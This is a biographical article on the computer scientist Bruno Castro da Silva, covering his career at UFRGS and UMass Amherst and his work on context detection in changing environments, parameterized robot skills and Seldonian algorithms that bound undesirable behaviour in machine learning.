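# Bruno Castro da Silva: career and main works in reinforcement learning

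## Career: from Porto Alegre to a professorship at UMass Amherst

Bruno Castro da Silva is a Brazilian computer scientist who works on AI safety and on reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. He is an assistant professor in the Manning College of Information and Computer Sciences at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass Amherst), where he and Philip Thomas direct the Autonomous Learning Lab (ALL). He earned his first two degrees at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) in Porto Alegre and his doctorate at UMass Amherst. He then returned to UFRGS as a professor before moving back to UMass Amherst in 2021. He has published as both da Silva and Castro da Silva.

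On his web page, *Bruno Castro da Silva*, Castro da Silva says he aims to develop tools that would let reinforcement learning handle difficult real tasks in homes and workplaces, safely and with as little human intervention as possible. He singles out two problems. The first is how an algorithm can break a complex task into simpler ones by itself and learn a reusable skill for each. The second is how it can learn those skills in a way that meets a user's safety requirements with high probability. He began working on reusable skills in his doctorate, and has done much of his work on safety with Thomas.

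### Reinforcement learning and Andrew Barto

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, acts, observes what follows, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward. Castro da Silva (2025), in *COMPSCI 687*, his graduate course syllabus, summarizes the agent's problem as one recurring question: "What should be done next?" The agent has to learn from the results of its own choices because no supervisor gives it the right answers for a set of sample situations. His examples include how much insulin to inject, when a drone should drop a package, and what a robot should do next to clean a kitchen faster.

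Suppose the kitchen robot is a vacuum cleaner whose battery is either full or low, and at each step it can sweep or go to its charger. The two battery levels are the states, and the two options are the actions. A reward is a number for how good the immediate outcome of an action was. Sweeping normally gives a reward of 3. If the robot sweeps on a full battery, the battery ends up low half the time. If it sweeps on a low battery, one time in five it gets stranded and receives −10 instead of 3. Its owner then carries it to the charger, where the battery refills. Charging gives a reward of 0 and always fills the battery. States, actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an RL problem. "Markov" refers to the assumption that those chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got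 there.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. A good policy earns a large total reward over time. Researchers usually discount later rewards, so the total is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. On a low battery, sweeping the kitchen earns 0.4 on average (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10) and charging earns nothing, so a robot that maximized only the next reward would always sweep. With γ = 0.9 and a full battery at the start, always sweeping has an expected total of about 14.0, compared with about 20.7 for sweeping on a full battery and charging on a low one.

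An RL agent usually doesn't have the probabilities needed to calculate this directly. In Q-learning, one common method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. Each time it takes the action, receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′, it moves the estimate slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the action it currently estimates to be best in s′. It must also keep trying actions that look worse, since its estimates may be wrong.

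Da Silva's doctoral supervisor, Andrew Barto, developed many of the basic methods of reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton, and the two wrote its standard textbook. They shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Barto founded the Autonomous Learning Laboratory (ALL), where Sutton was an early doctoral student, finishing in 1984. The lab lists 28 doctorates under Barto, of which the last three, in 2015, were those of Chris Vigorito, Thomas and da Silva. Sridhar Mahadevan, another former director, supervised many of the lab's other doctorates in the years between. Thomas and da Silva now run the lab.

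### Porto Alegre and the doctorate at Amherst

Da Silva received his bachelor's degree in computer science, cum laude, from UFRGS in 2004 and completed his master's there under Ana Bazzan in 2007. His student publications cover a firewall for ordinary computer users, a first attempt at a physiological model of emotions, and ITSUMO, a system for simulating and managing urban traffic that he built with Bazzan and others. His work on traffic seems to have led him to RL, or at least he took up both around the same time. His own publication list includes several 2006 papers on traffic lights that learn their timing. That same year, he, Basso, Bazzan and Engel studied the more general question of what an agent should do when its environment changes.

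Castro da Silva first read Sutton and Barto's textbook in 2005. In his dissertation, *Learning Parameterized Skills* (2015), he recalls being amazed at how elegantly and briefly Barto introduced the field. He also recalls finding it hard to imagine that two years later he would be living in another country and working with Barto, which puts his move to Amherst in 2007. He probably had some idea of what to expect there, because Victor Lesser, an Amherst professor known for work on systems of many cooperating agents, had been advising him since before he applied.

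The dissertation is about skills that an agent can adapt to tasks it has never practised. Barto chaired the committee, whose other members were Mahadevan, Roderic Grupen and Neil Berthier. In his acknowledgments, Castro da Silva traces part of the thesis directly to Mahadevan's studies of manifold learning, a family of methods for finding simple geometric structure in complicated data. He also gives much credit to George Konidaris, a fellow student in the lab and his co-author on the main papers, and thanks Grupen and Berthier for early feedback.

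In 2012 he also published TD-Δπ, an algorithm for efficient exploration, with Barto. The same year he wrote a technical report with Barto and Jim Kurose on sensing policies for weather radars, or rules for where and how a radar should scan. By his own account, he also worked with Lesser from 2011 to 2015 on "organizationally adept agents" and on ways to coordinate many agents that are learning at once. Two papers with Daniel Corkill, Lesser and others, from 2012 and 2013, use annotated guidelines to influence what such agents do, so that a designer can steer the group without scripting each member. In later work with Dan Garant, Lesser and Chongjie Zhang, agents share experience to learn faster. Lesser supported all this work even when, as Castro da Silva put it in his dissertation, their interests did not line up perfectly.

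Sources differ on the year of da Silva's doctorate. His own page and his UMass Amherst college profile give 2014, while the dissertation's title page is dated February 2015 and the lab's alumni table lists 2015. Most likely, he finished the work in 2014 and the university conferred the degree the following February. This fits the acknowledgments, where he thanks Barto for "these incredible seven years", which would run from 2007 to 2014. For the formal degree, 2015 is the safer date.

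### Rome, Adobe, MIT and UFRGS

During his doctorate, da Silva also began working in Rome as a visiting researcher at the Laboratory of Computational Embodied Neuroscience, part of Italy's Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies. He developed control algorithms there for the iCub, a humanoid robot. He credits his host, Gianluca Baldassarre, with helping him consolidate the idea behind his thesis and with support that was crucial to getting a robot to learn skills.

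The dates of these visits also differ between sources. His entry in BrCris, a Brazilian database of researchers, combines two older biographies, one from his time at MIT and the other from his time as a professor at UFRGS. Both place him in Rome at various times from 2011 to 2013, while his own page lists visits from 2011 to 2018. Probably the longer span is right and the older biographies were never updated to include the later trips. He and Baldassarre certainly kept working together, publishing papers in 2015 and 2019 with Vieri Santucci, Emilio Cartoni and others on robots that keep learning new skills without a fixed end point.

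In the summer of 2014 he worked at Adobe Research in California on large-scale optimization for digital marketing, specifically on constructing good features, the measured quantities from which a model makes its predictions. In 2015 he took a postdoctoral position at the Aerospace Controls Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The MIT connection led to a 2018 tutorial on Gaussian processes, written with Miao Liu, Girish Chowdhary, Shih-Yuan Liu and Jonathan How. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty estimates are useful to a controller that has to act before it has much data.

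He then became a professor at the Institute of Informatics at UFRGS, where he had been a student. He must have started between his 2015 post at MIT and his move in 2021, but none of his biographies gives the year. They also don't say when he became an associate professor, the rank he held by the time he left. A 2016 workshop paper with Fernando Stefanello and Bazzan, on how drivers choose routes, might suggest he started early in that period, but he could have written it before joining UFRGS as a professor.

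Route choice became one of his main subjects at UFRGS, again with Bazzan and also with Gabriel Ramos, Roxana Rădulescu and others. Each driver in such a model is a learning agent that picks a route, experiences a travel time and adjusts. When all drivers learn what is fastest for themselves, the average trip can end up longer than necessary. In papers from 2018 and 2020, Ramos, da Silva, Rădulescu and Bazzan worked on tolls as a remedy. Tolls change which routes drivers learn to prefer, and the right tolls lead selfish learners to choices that are efficient for the whole network. Two other papers with Ramos and Bazzan are about regret, the difference between the results of a driver's chosen routes and those of the best available route. Drivers cannot observe that difference directly because they have not driven the alternatives that day, so they have to estimate it from experience or get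 help from travel information.

Da Silva's other collaborations in this period were more varied. He worked with Rafael Garcia, João Comba and colleagues on visual tools for people who design neural networks, and with Aline Weber, Lucas Alegre and Jim Torresen on a system that generates melodies. He also kept up his ties with Amherst. In 2019, two years before he rejoined the university, he, Thomas, Barto and three other co-authors published a paper in *Science* on preventing undesirable behaviour in machine learning.

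### Back at Amherst

Da Silva joined the Manning College as an assistant professor in 2021. This was a lower rank than the associate professorship he had held in Brazil, but assistant professor is the usual entry rank on the American tenure track, and a Brazilian rank doesn't automatically carry over. The university's pages still listed him as assistant professor and co-director of the lab in the summer of 2026. He is not among the 42 tenure awards that UMass Amherst announced in June 2025, or the 34 for the Amherst campus in the University of Massachusetts Board of Trustees' *Final Votes* (2026) of June 2. There is no public sign of a promotion since then, so he is probably still an assistant professor as of late 2026.

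He teaches COMPSCI 687, the graduate course on reinforcement learning. In the autumn of 2025 it met twice a week, with a parallel online section and four teaching assistants. The course starts with Markov decision processes, then covers the main families of RL algorithms. It may also cover RL safety, hierarchical and multi-agent learning, and links to animal learning. Homework and a midterm exam each count for 40% of the grade, and a project counts for the remaining 20%. Castro da Silva's reason for the project is that RL is turning from an academic curiosity into a practical tool, so students should know how to implement, tune and deploy it. Parts of the course follow the second edition of Sutton and Barto, the textbook that drew him into the field.

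As a doctoral student he won the department's Outstanding Teaching Assistant Award, sponsored by Yahoo. He has since received several awards for reviewing, as a Distinguished Reviewer and Distinguished Senior Program Committee Member, and he regularly reviews for most large machine learning and robotics conferences. According to UMass Amherst, he is also interested in encouraging women and other underrepresented groups to go into science and engineering. A separate profile at the university's Institute for Applied Life Sciences, *Bruno Castro da Silva*, lists affiliations in personalized health monitoring and in robotics for health and mobility.

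The Autonomous Learning Laboratory lists eight current doctoral students but doesn't specify which of its two directors supervises each, so it is hard to tell exactly which students are da Silva's. Coauthorship gives some indication. Dhawal Gupta and Shreyas Chaudhari are each first author on several papers with him. Aline Weber, now a doctoral student in the lab, was already publishing with him in 2019, before he left UFRGS. The lab's alumni table, which runs to 2025, lists no doctorates completed under him.

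## Learning in changing environments and reusable robot skills

Q-learning assumes that the environment keeps behaving in the same way. Researchers call an environment non-stationary if its behaviour or rewards change over time. Road traffic is an example. A signal timing that clears a junction at eight in the morning may cause a long queue at six in the evening, and an accident can change the pattern without warning. A Q-learning agent can adapt to such changes, but it overwrites its old estimates, so it has to relearn the morning traffic the next day.

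### RL-CD and traffic lights

In *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (2006), da Silva, Basso and colleagues at UFRGS proposed a way to keep old knowledge when the environment changes. Their method, RL-CD, suits environments that switch between a limited number of contexts, such as rush hour and quiet traffic. Each context is an ordinary MDP for as long as it lasts. The agent doesn't know in advance how many contexts there are or when they will change.

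The agent keeps a separate model and policy for each context it has found so far. Each model estimates rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. After every step, the agent gives each model a score e for how well it would have predicted what just happened. Predictions about situations on which a model has little data score close to zero, whether they are right or wrong. The agent then moves each model's running quality E slightly towards the new score: E ← E + ρ(e − E), with ρ between 0 and 1. It follows the policy of the model with the highest quality and updates only that model. If even the best model falls below a minimum quality, the agent starts a new, empty one.

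Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, the minimum quality is 0, ρ is 0.1, and the morning model's quality is 0.8. The traffic changes, and every prediction now scores −0.6. The quality drops to 0.66, then 0.53, and falls below zero on the ninth step. A single odd event would have lowered the quality by only 0.14, leaving it well above the minimum. With a larger ρ or a higher minimum, the agent would notice changes sooner but would also create more models for changes that never happened. The designer has to choose these numbers, and good values may differ between environments.

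Da Silva and colleagues found that RL-CD outperformed two standard RL algorithms in a simple changing environment and a noisier one. It also had advantages over methods designed specifically for changing environments. The traffic problem was a 3 × 3 grid of junctions with two patterns of unbalanced flow. Each signal's state was how full its incoming roads were, on a scale of three levels, and its actions were three ready-made signal plans. Later that year, in *Reinforcement learning-based control of traffic lights in non-stationary environments*, de Oliveira, Bazzan and colleagues (2006) applied the method in a simulator that models individual vehicles. The simulated drivers behave partly at random, for example in when they slow down, so the signals had to cope with noise as well as changes in flow. The states and actions remained as simple as before.

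In 2021 Lucas Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva published a successor in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*. It uses a statistical test to detect changes. The agent compares how probable its recent observations are under the current model and under an alternative, and declares a change once the accumulated evidence is strong enough. Unlike RL-CD's minimum quality, this test bounds the rate of false alarms, and the method keeps the detection delay as short as it can within that bound. The models are neural networks that output probabilities, so the method can handle continuous problems with many variables. On such problems it outperformed standard RL algorithms and meta-learning methods, which train on many tasks in advance to adapt quickly to a new one.

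A traffic signal's need for context detection depends partly on its sensors. In *Quantifying the impact of non-stationarity in reinforcement learning-based traffic signal control* (Alegre et al., 2021), the same three researchers simulated a 4 × 4 grid of junctions with a Q-learning agent at each. Every 20,000 steps, the traffic switched between an even flow and one with three times as many cars going west–east as north–south, while the total number of cars stayed the same. In even traffic, the trained agents reduced total waiting time to about 500 seconds, compared with about 2,200 for a fixed timetable that gave each direction 35 seconds of green.

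Some agents received both queue lengths and the density of traffic on the approach roads. They did badly when the uneven traffic first arrived, but recovered quickly and had no trouble when it came back. Agents that received only queue lengths had to relearn how to handle it. When Alegre et al. also made the queue measurement coarser, with four levels instead of ten, waiting times after one of the switches rose as much as threefold.

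This is probably because an agent with density readings can tell the two traffic patterns apart as different states, so it can store separate values for each in one table. Without those readings, the same state seems to change its behaviour for no reason. Alegre et al. suggest that better sensors may therefore help more than cleverer learning algorithms. They didn't include RL-CD or its successor in the comparison, though. Sensors that measure density along a whole street are also expensive, so context detection still seems useful for a city that can afford only queue detectors.

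### Parameterized skills

RL-CD stores a separate policy for each context, which is practical for a handful of traffic patterns. A robot that has to hit a target anywhere on a wall would need a separate policy for every point. The options framework of Sutton, Precup and Singh, then the usual way to give RL agents reusable skills, had the same limitation because each skill was a single policy. In 2012 Castro da Silva, George Konidaris and Barto proposed a skill that produces a policy for each new task. Their example was a football-playing agent that practises a few kicks and can then kick with any force in any direction. This agent is given a description of its task, whereas RL-CD's traffic signals have to infer their context.

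The description is a list of numbers τ, the task parameters, such as the coordinates of a target. Another list θ, the policy parameters, specifies a policy, such as the shape and timing of a throw. A parameterized skill is a function Θ that takes τ and returns θ. The aim is to find the function that maximizes

∫ P(τ) J(π_Θ(τ), τ) dτ

where P(τ) is the probability density of task τ, and J is the total reward that the agent can expect on the task with the policy the skill returns. In other words, the skill should do well on average over the tasks the agent is likely to meet.

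The method has four steps:

1. Draw some sample tasks and learn a good policy for each.
2. Treat each policy as a point in a space with one dimension per policy parameter, and find how many separate surfaces the points lie on.
3. Train a classifier that predicts from a task's parameters which surface its solution is on.
4. For each surface, fit regressions that predict the policy parameters from the task parameters.

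For a new task, the classifier picks a surface, and that surface's regressions produce the policy. The agent can use this policy immediately or improve it with further practice.

A target on a wall can move in only two directions, so if the solution changes smoothly as the target moves, the solutions form a two-dimensional surface, however many parameters the policy has. If some targets need a different kind of movement, the solutions form more than one surface. A single regression across two surfaces would blend the two movements and might produce one that misses the target.

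### Throwing darts and balls

Castro da Silva, Konidaris and Barto tested this on a simulated arm that throws darts at targets on the walls and ceiling of a room 4 metres wide and 3 metres high. The arm has three links but only one motor, at the second joint, so it has to swing the other links into place. Its policy has 37 parameters: 35 weights that shape the movement, one that sets its goal, and one that sets when to release the dart. For each of 60 random targets, a standard search algorithm adjusted these parameters after every 20 throws until a dart landed within 5 cm of the target.

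The solutions lay on two separate surfaces, one for targets to the left of the arm and one for targets to its right, with the break almost directly overhead. Each surface was two-dimensional, as expected. The program had no prior information that there were two ways to throw.

With 6 examples, the skill predicted policy parameters for new targets with an average error of about 6%, and with about 15 examples the error settled at around 3%. Throws made before any practice on the new target still missed by an average of 70 cm after 10 examples and 30 cm after 24, evidently because small errors in the parameters can add up to a large miss. The skill is therefore mainly useful as a starting point. An arm learning from scratch needed an average of 22 policy updates to reach the required accuracy, while one starting from the skill's prediction needed 4 with 9 training examples and about 2 with 20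 or more.

Learning the training examples also takes practice. At 22 updates each, 9 examples take 198 updates. The skill then saves 18 updates on each new target, so it makes up for the training after 11 new targets. The actual number is probably lower because the researchers sped up training by starting each search from solutions they already had. A parameterized skill is worthwhile for an agent that will face many variations of a task, and much less so for one that will face only three or four.

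In 2014 da Silva moved the method to a physical robot with colleagues including Gianluca Baldassarre, his host in Rome. *Learning Parameterized Motor Skills on a Humanoid Robot* describes their work with the iCub, which is about the size of a three-and-a-half-year-old child and has 53 motorized joints. The iCub had to throw a plastic ball at a bottle placed anywhere on a 90 × 90 cm board on the floor. The researchers first recorded an overhand throw by guiding the robot's body through it, then let the robot vary seven parameters of that throw, including the angle and speed of the torso, the rotation of the shoulder and the extension of the elbow. A policy counted as a solution once it hit its target four times out of five.

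From solutions for 30 random targets, the method again found two surfaces, one for throws to the left and one for throws to the right. The robot always threw with its right hand, so targets far to the left needed a different torso movement. After about 8 training examples, the average miss on new targets fell to 6 cm, which was the diameter of the bottle and close enough to knock it over on average. The skill was also more accurate than repeating the throw for the nearest known target, a comparison that the dart experiment did not include.

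The iCub needed fewer examples than the dart arm and was more accurate, but its problem was easier. It had a much smaller target area and seven parameters instead of 37, and the demonstration had already supplied most of the throwing motion. Even so, a method that needs hundreds of examples would have been of little use on a physical robot, because physical robots are slow and wear out.

da Silva and colleagues also found a use for throws that missed. A ball that misses the bottle still lands somewhere, so the throw is a correct solution for a target at that point. Their program added it to the training set unless its parameters were too far from the surface for that part of the board. They didn't measure how many throws this saved. A similar idea became widely used in RL after researchers at OpenAI published it in 2017 as hindsight experience replay.

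### Choosing what to practise

Both throwing experiments used random practice targets, although some targets teach an agent more than others. da Silva, Konidaris and Barto (2014), in *Active Learning of Parameterized Skills*, let the agent choose. It keeps a Gaussian process model of its own performance, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every possible task. To evaluate a candidate task, the agent imagines that practice there goes well, with a result at the upper end of the model's 95% confidence interval. It then calculates how much that result would raise the predicted scores on all the other tasks:

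EISP(τ) = ∫ P(τ′) (μ̂(τ′) − μ(τ′)) dτ′

Here EISP stands for expected improvement in skill performance, μ is the score the model predicts now, and μ̂ is the score it would predict after the imagined result. The agent practises the task with the highest EISP, updates both the skill and the model, and chooses again. The model gives recent results more weight because old ones go out of date as the skill improves.

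Da Silva and colleagues tested EISP on a simulated catapult in mountainous terrain. The agent knew only the horizontal distance to each target, not the shape of the terrain, and had to learn the right launch angle and speed. The researchers compared EISP with four other rules for choosing targets, averaging the results over 50 randomly generated terrains. One rule chose targets uniformly at random, and another chose them at random in proportion to how often they would come up. The other two came from Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for finding the maximum of an unknown function.

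EISP did best. A rule called expected improvement did worst, as it kept choosing targets the agent could already hit, for tiny gains. A rule that always picked the target with the lowest predicted performance kept choosing shots that were too hard. With EISP, the agent spent little time on one group of easy targets even though they came up often, because it could already generalize to them. It practised longer on a difficult stretch of terrain at the far end and moved on when it expected no further gain.

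EISP was tested on a simulated catapult, where each shot takes almost no time or effort, so choosing practice tasks well mattered least there. The iCub paper from the same year still used random targets and described the choice of practice tasks as an important open question. EISP's choice is also based on only the next practice task, so it could miss a sequence of tasks whose benefit comes later.

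### Do similar tasks have similar solutions?

In his dissertation, Castro da Silva states the assumption behind this method, that similar tasks usually have similar solutions, and gives a counterexample. A horse walks at speeds below 4 miles per hour, trots at about 5 and gallops from about 12. A small increase in speed near one of these boundaries requires a completely different movement. The method handles this by putting each gait on its own surface, as it did with throws to the left and right.

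This works well if there are only a few breaks and enough examples on both sides of each. But in the catapult task, two nearby targets on rough ground may be on opposite sides of a ridge and need very different shots. If there are many such breaks, the agent has to solve so many sample tasks to find them that it loses most of the benefit of generalizing. The 2012 paper acknowledges that a very irregular space could require an unreasonable number of training tasks.

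The same task can also have several good solutions. On flat ground and without air resistance, a catapult hits the same target at 30° and at 60° with the same launch speed. If one training example uses the low shot and a nearby one uses the high shot, a regression may average them to 45°, which overshoots by about 15%. On the iCub, the check on reused throws was meant to prevent the program from mixing incompatible solutions in this way.

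The surfaces in the experiments are also smooth partly because of how the researchers trained the robots. The dart arm began each search from earlier solutions, and every iCub throw was a variation on one demonstrated movement. Both choices make neighbouring solutions more alike than they would be if the robot learned each one from scratch. This isn't a problem for the method, which needs only one consistent set of good solutions. But the experiments don't show whether policies learned independently, for example by different robots, would be consistent enough to combine.

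The 2012 paper also left open what to do if the mix of tasks changes in a way the agent doesn't know about. RL-CD addressed a similar problem, in which the environment changes rather than the mix of tasks.

### Robot learning since then

These results were strong for their time, when it was unusual for a humanoid to learn an accurate throw from eight examples. Robot learning has since moved towards large neural networks that train on demonstrations of many tasks and take camera images and often a written instruction as input. In 2012 Castro da Silva, Konidaris and Barto considered the simplest version of this, a single policy that takes the task description as part of its input. They rejected it because learning would be slow and the policy would have to be much more complex. They were probably right given the data and computing power of the time, but larger networks and datasets have since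 made the approach practical.

Parameterized skills remain in use as building blocks for longer plans. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2024), which cites the 2014 paper on active learning, is about how robots that already have such skills can decide which to practise to complete long tasks. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) applies a related idea to records of AI agents' successful runs. It turns the steps shared by several runs into a kind of flow chart that an agent can reuse on new tasks, with parameters for the details that differ. These skills specify which action comes next, whereas the dart arm's skill produced the 37 numbers needed for one continuous movement.

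## Seldonian algorithms: learning with limits on undesirable behaviour

An algorithm that sets insulin doses or screens loan applicants can harm people while it learns. Da Silva has worked on this problem mainly with Thomas, his fellow student under Barto. The earliest joint paper on his publication list is *Energetic Natural Gradient Descent*, which they wrote with Christoph Dann and Emma Brunskill for the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It is about choosing the direction of each learning step, not about safety.

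The safety work grew out of Thomas's earlier research on RL for online advertising. His algorithms replaced an advertising policy only if the data showed, with high probability, that the new one would perform at least as well as the user required. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas, Castro da Silva, Barto and Brunskill extended this idea to other kinds of undesirable behaviour and other branches of machine learning. *Science* published the final version in November 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, with Yuriy Brun, a professor at UMass Amherst, and Stephen Giguere, one of Thomas's doctoral students, as additional authors.

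### Moving the burden to the designer

A Seldonian algorithm is a learning algorithm that lets the user define undesirable behaviour and keeps the chance of returning a solution that behaves that way below a limit the user sets. A solution is whatever the algorithm learns, such as a policy or a formula for predicting grades. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who, like these algorithms, works with probabilities. Asimov's laws of robotics, by contrast, are absolute, and in his stories they fail to keep robots under control.

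Most learning algorithms look for the solution with the highest score on some objective, such as accuracy. A user who wants to prevent a certain behaviour can subtract a penalty for it from the score, but then has to choose the penalty's weight. Too low a weight lets the behaviour continue, and too high a weight may make the solution needlessly inaccurate. The right weight depends on details of the problem that the user usually doesn't know.

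Thomas and colleagues show how hard it can be even to find the cause of bad behaviour. Suppose a company predicts job applicants' ability from their résumé scores. The applicants come from two equally large groups, with average abilities of 1 and −1. Each score is the applicant's true ability plus random noise, which varies as much as ability does within a group. The most accurate prediction is two-thirds of the score. On average, this prediction is a third of a point too low for the stronger group (0.67 instead of 1) and a third of a point too high for the weaker group (−0.67 instead of −1).

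This formula doesn't use group membership, the training data are balanced and unbiased, and more data wouldn't help. The gap arises because pulling uncertain predictions towards the overall average makes them more accurate. A hiring manager could hardly be expected to work this out. On UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a website about the *Science* paper, the researchers therefore suggest asking how they could have designed an algorithm that let the user avoid the problem, rather than what the user did wrong.

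Their framework gives the designer this goal:

maximize f(a) subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for each constraint g

Here a is the learning algorithm, D is its data, and a(D) is the solution it returns. The function f measures how useful the algorithm is. The user chooses g, which is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and δ, the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns such a solution. If there are several constraints, each can have its own δ.

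The probability applies to the algorithm because a particular solution either meets the constraint or doesn't. Since the data are random, an unlucky sample can make a bad solution look good. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may return an unacceptable solution for at most 5% of possible data sets. This does not mean that the solution will harm at most 5% of people.

The designer has to make sure the algorithm works for many choices of g, including ones the designer has never seen. The user has to define the undesirable behaviour, but doesn't need to know which solutions cause it. With an insulin pump, for example, a medical researcher could mark the past days on which blood sugar fell too low. Giguere developed an interface in which users write their own formulas from quantities such as error rates for men and women.

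The user still has the difficult task of deciding which harm matters, how to measure it and how much of it is acceptable. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't give machines human values or prevent harms that the user never considered. It mainly takes over the statistical work, which is valuable because many people who use machine learning have no training in statistics.

### The safety test

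The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts. In the 2017 regression experiments, 20% was for choosing a solution and 80% for testing it.
2. Use the smaller part to choose a candidate, the best-performing solution that seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the held-out part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour at the confidence level the user asked for.
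4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The algorithm splits the data because a search through thousands of solutions will often find one that looks safe on the search data by luck. The held-out data isn't used to choose the candidate, so the candidate can't have been picked for looking safe on it. A poor method of choosing candidates will make more of them fail the test, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

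One way to calculate the bound is Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any quantity with a known range. For m independent cases, the bound is the measured mean plus a margin of

b √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

where b is the width of the range. Suppose a quantity lies between −1 and 1, so b = 2, and its true mean must not exceed 0.05. The user sets δ = 0.05, and the candidate has a measured mean of 0.02. With 5,000 held-out cases, the margin is about 0.035, so the bound is 0.055 and the candidate fails. With 20,000 cases, the margin is about 0.017, so the bound is 0.037 and it passes.

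The candidate may have been acceptable, but 5,000 cases were too few to show it; about 6,700 would have been enough. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, halving it takes four times as much data. Increasing confidence takes less additional data. With 20,000 cases, reducing δ from 5% to 1% widens the margin only from 0.017 to 0.021.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it has to hold for every distribution within the range. In the job-applicant example, with a limit of 0.1 on the gap between the groups, the Hoeffding version needed about 500,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time. A version based on Student's t-test needed about 1,500. If the measurements in the worked example had a standard deviation of 0.3, the t-test's margin with 5,000 cases would be about 0.007.

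The t-test assumes the average of the measurements is roughly normally distributed. This is usually reasonable for large samples, but the guarantee is only approximate, so the researchers call algorithms that use the test "quasi-Seldonian". In 2,000 trials for each amount of data, the t-test version still returned unacceptable solutions less than 5% of the time. The main experiments with real students and simulated patients also used t-tests, so their results depend on this approximation.

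A user of a Seldonian algorithm may wait for months and get no solution. Thomas and colleagues say the method is best suited to problems where an existing way of making decisions, such as a doctor's current treatment plan, can stay in place. They accept that it may not suit problems where a new decision has to be made. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would technically be Seldonian, but it would not be very useful. They also argue that a lack of data does not justify going back to a method with no guarantee.

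Users may be tempted to keep trying after a failed test. If a user tests 20 unacceptable candidates on separate data sets, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing held-out data can also invalidate the guarantee, because the user learns from each result what is likely to pass. A careful user would have to collect new data or divide δ among the planned attempts.

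### Predicting students' grades

The researchers' main fairness experiment used the records of 43,303 Brazilian students. The algorithms had to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a 0 to 4 scale, from nine entrance exam scores. The data were collected to evaluate Brazil's university quota system. The students were most likely at UFRGS, the only Brazilian university among the authors' institutions, and da Silva probably supplied the data, but the 2017 paper doesn't say so.

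The user defined unfairness as a large difference between the average prediction errors for men and women. This definition allowed higher predictions for one sex if that sex actually got higher grades. Three standard methods (linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest) all predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of 0.27 or 0.28 grade points between the average errors. A university that used such predictions to choose among applicants would put women at a clear disadvantage.

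The Seldonian versions had to keep the gap within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Their measured gaps were between 0.00 and 0.03, but their overall errors were slightly larger. Linear regression with a penalty for unfairness had a gap of 0.26 with a penalty weight of 0.1, and 0.04 with a weight of 1. A well-chosen penalty can work, but users would have to find the right weight and would still have no guarantee.

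The Seldonian versions never returned "No Solution Found" in this experiment, although that is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers trained each algorithm 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time, so the data sets were almost identical. A second experiment in Thomas et al. (2019) is a better test of reliability. It used 250 trials for each of several amounts of data, and the task was to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0. The researchers tested five common definitions of fairness separately, each with δ = 0.05:

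| Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact | The share of one sex predicted to reach 3.0 is at least 80% of the other's |
| Demographic parity | These shares differ by at most 20 percentage points |
| Equal opportunity | Rates of wrongly predicting a low average differ by at most 20 points |
| Predictive equality | Rates of wrongly predicting a high average differ by at most 20 points |
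| Equalized odds | The differences in the two error rates add up to at most 35 points |

They compared their method with two existing algorithms designed for fairness. Each did well on some definitions but produced very unfair results on at least one. Only the Seldonian algorithm met all five requirements with high probability.

Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* describes a later repeat of this experiment with 50 trials for each amount of data. The Seldonian method again needed the most data before it returned a solution, and was again the only one that always met the requirements. A newer version of Fairlearn, one of the competing tools, was almost as accurate as possible with nearly any amount of data, but usually violated the disparate impact requirement. The same research group ran the repeat, so it is not independent confirmation.

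Some fairness definitions also conflict. In the job-applicant example, no formula can give both groups similar average predictions and similar average errors, because the groups' true abilities differ. A Seldonian algorithm given both requirements should nearly always return "No Solution Found". This warns users that something is wrong, but they still have to decide which requirement to give up.

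### Simulated insulin treatment

In the other main experiment, an RL algorithm adjusted insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. Before each meal, the patient injects

(blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR

where CF and CR are settings that a doctor chooses for that person. If blood sugar is 60 units above the target, the meal has 60 grams of carbohydrates, CF is 12 and CR is 10, the dose is 11 units of insulin. With a CR of 8.5, it is about 12. Too much insulin can cause hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, and severe episodes can triple a patient's five-year death rate.

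Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in pre-clinical testing. Their simulated adult ate three meals of random size at random times each day. The doctor's initial plan allowed a CR from 8.5 to 11 and a CF from 10 to 15, and each day used a random pair of settings from that range. The algorithm could then choose one of 27 smaller ranges, each a quarter of the original size. Its reward penalized both high and low blood sugar, while a separate constraint required that hypoglycaemia not worsen.

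The algorithm estimated the effect of each smaller range from the past days on which the settings fell inside it. Six months of data would give about 45 such days per range. Since it tested all 27 ranges on the same data, it divided δ by 28 to cover them and the original plan. This makes each margin about 1.8 times as wide, but it keeps repeated tests from raising the total chance of error above δ.

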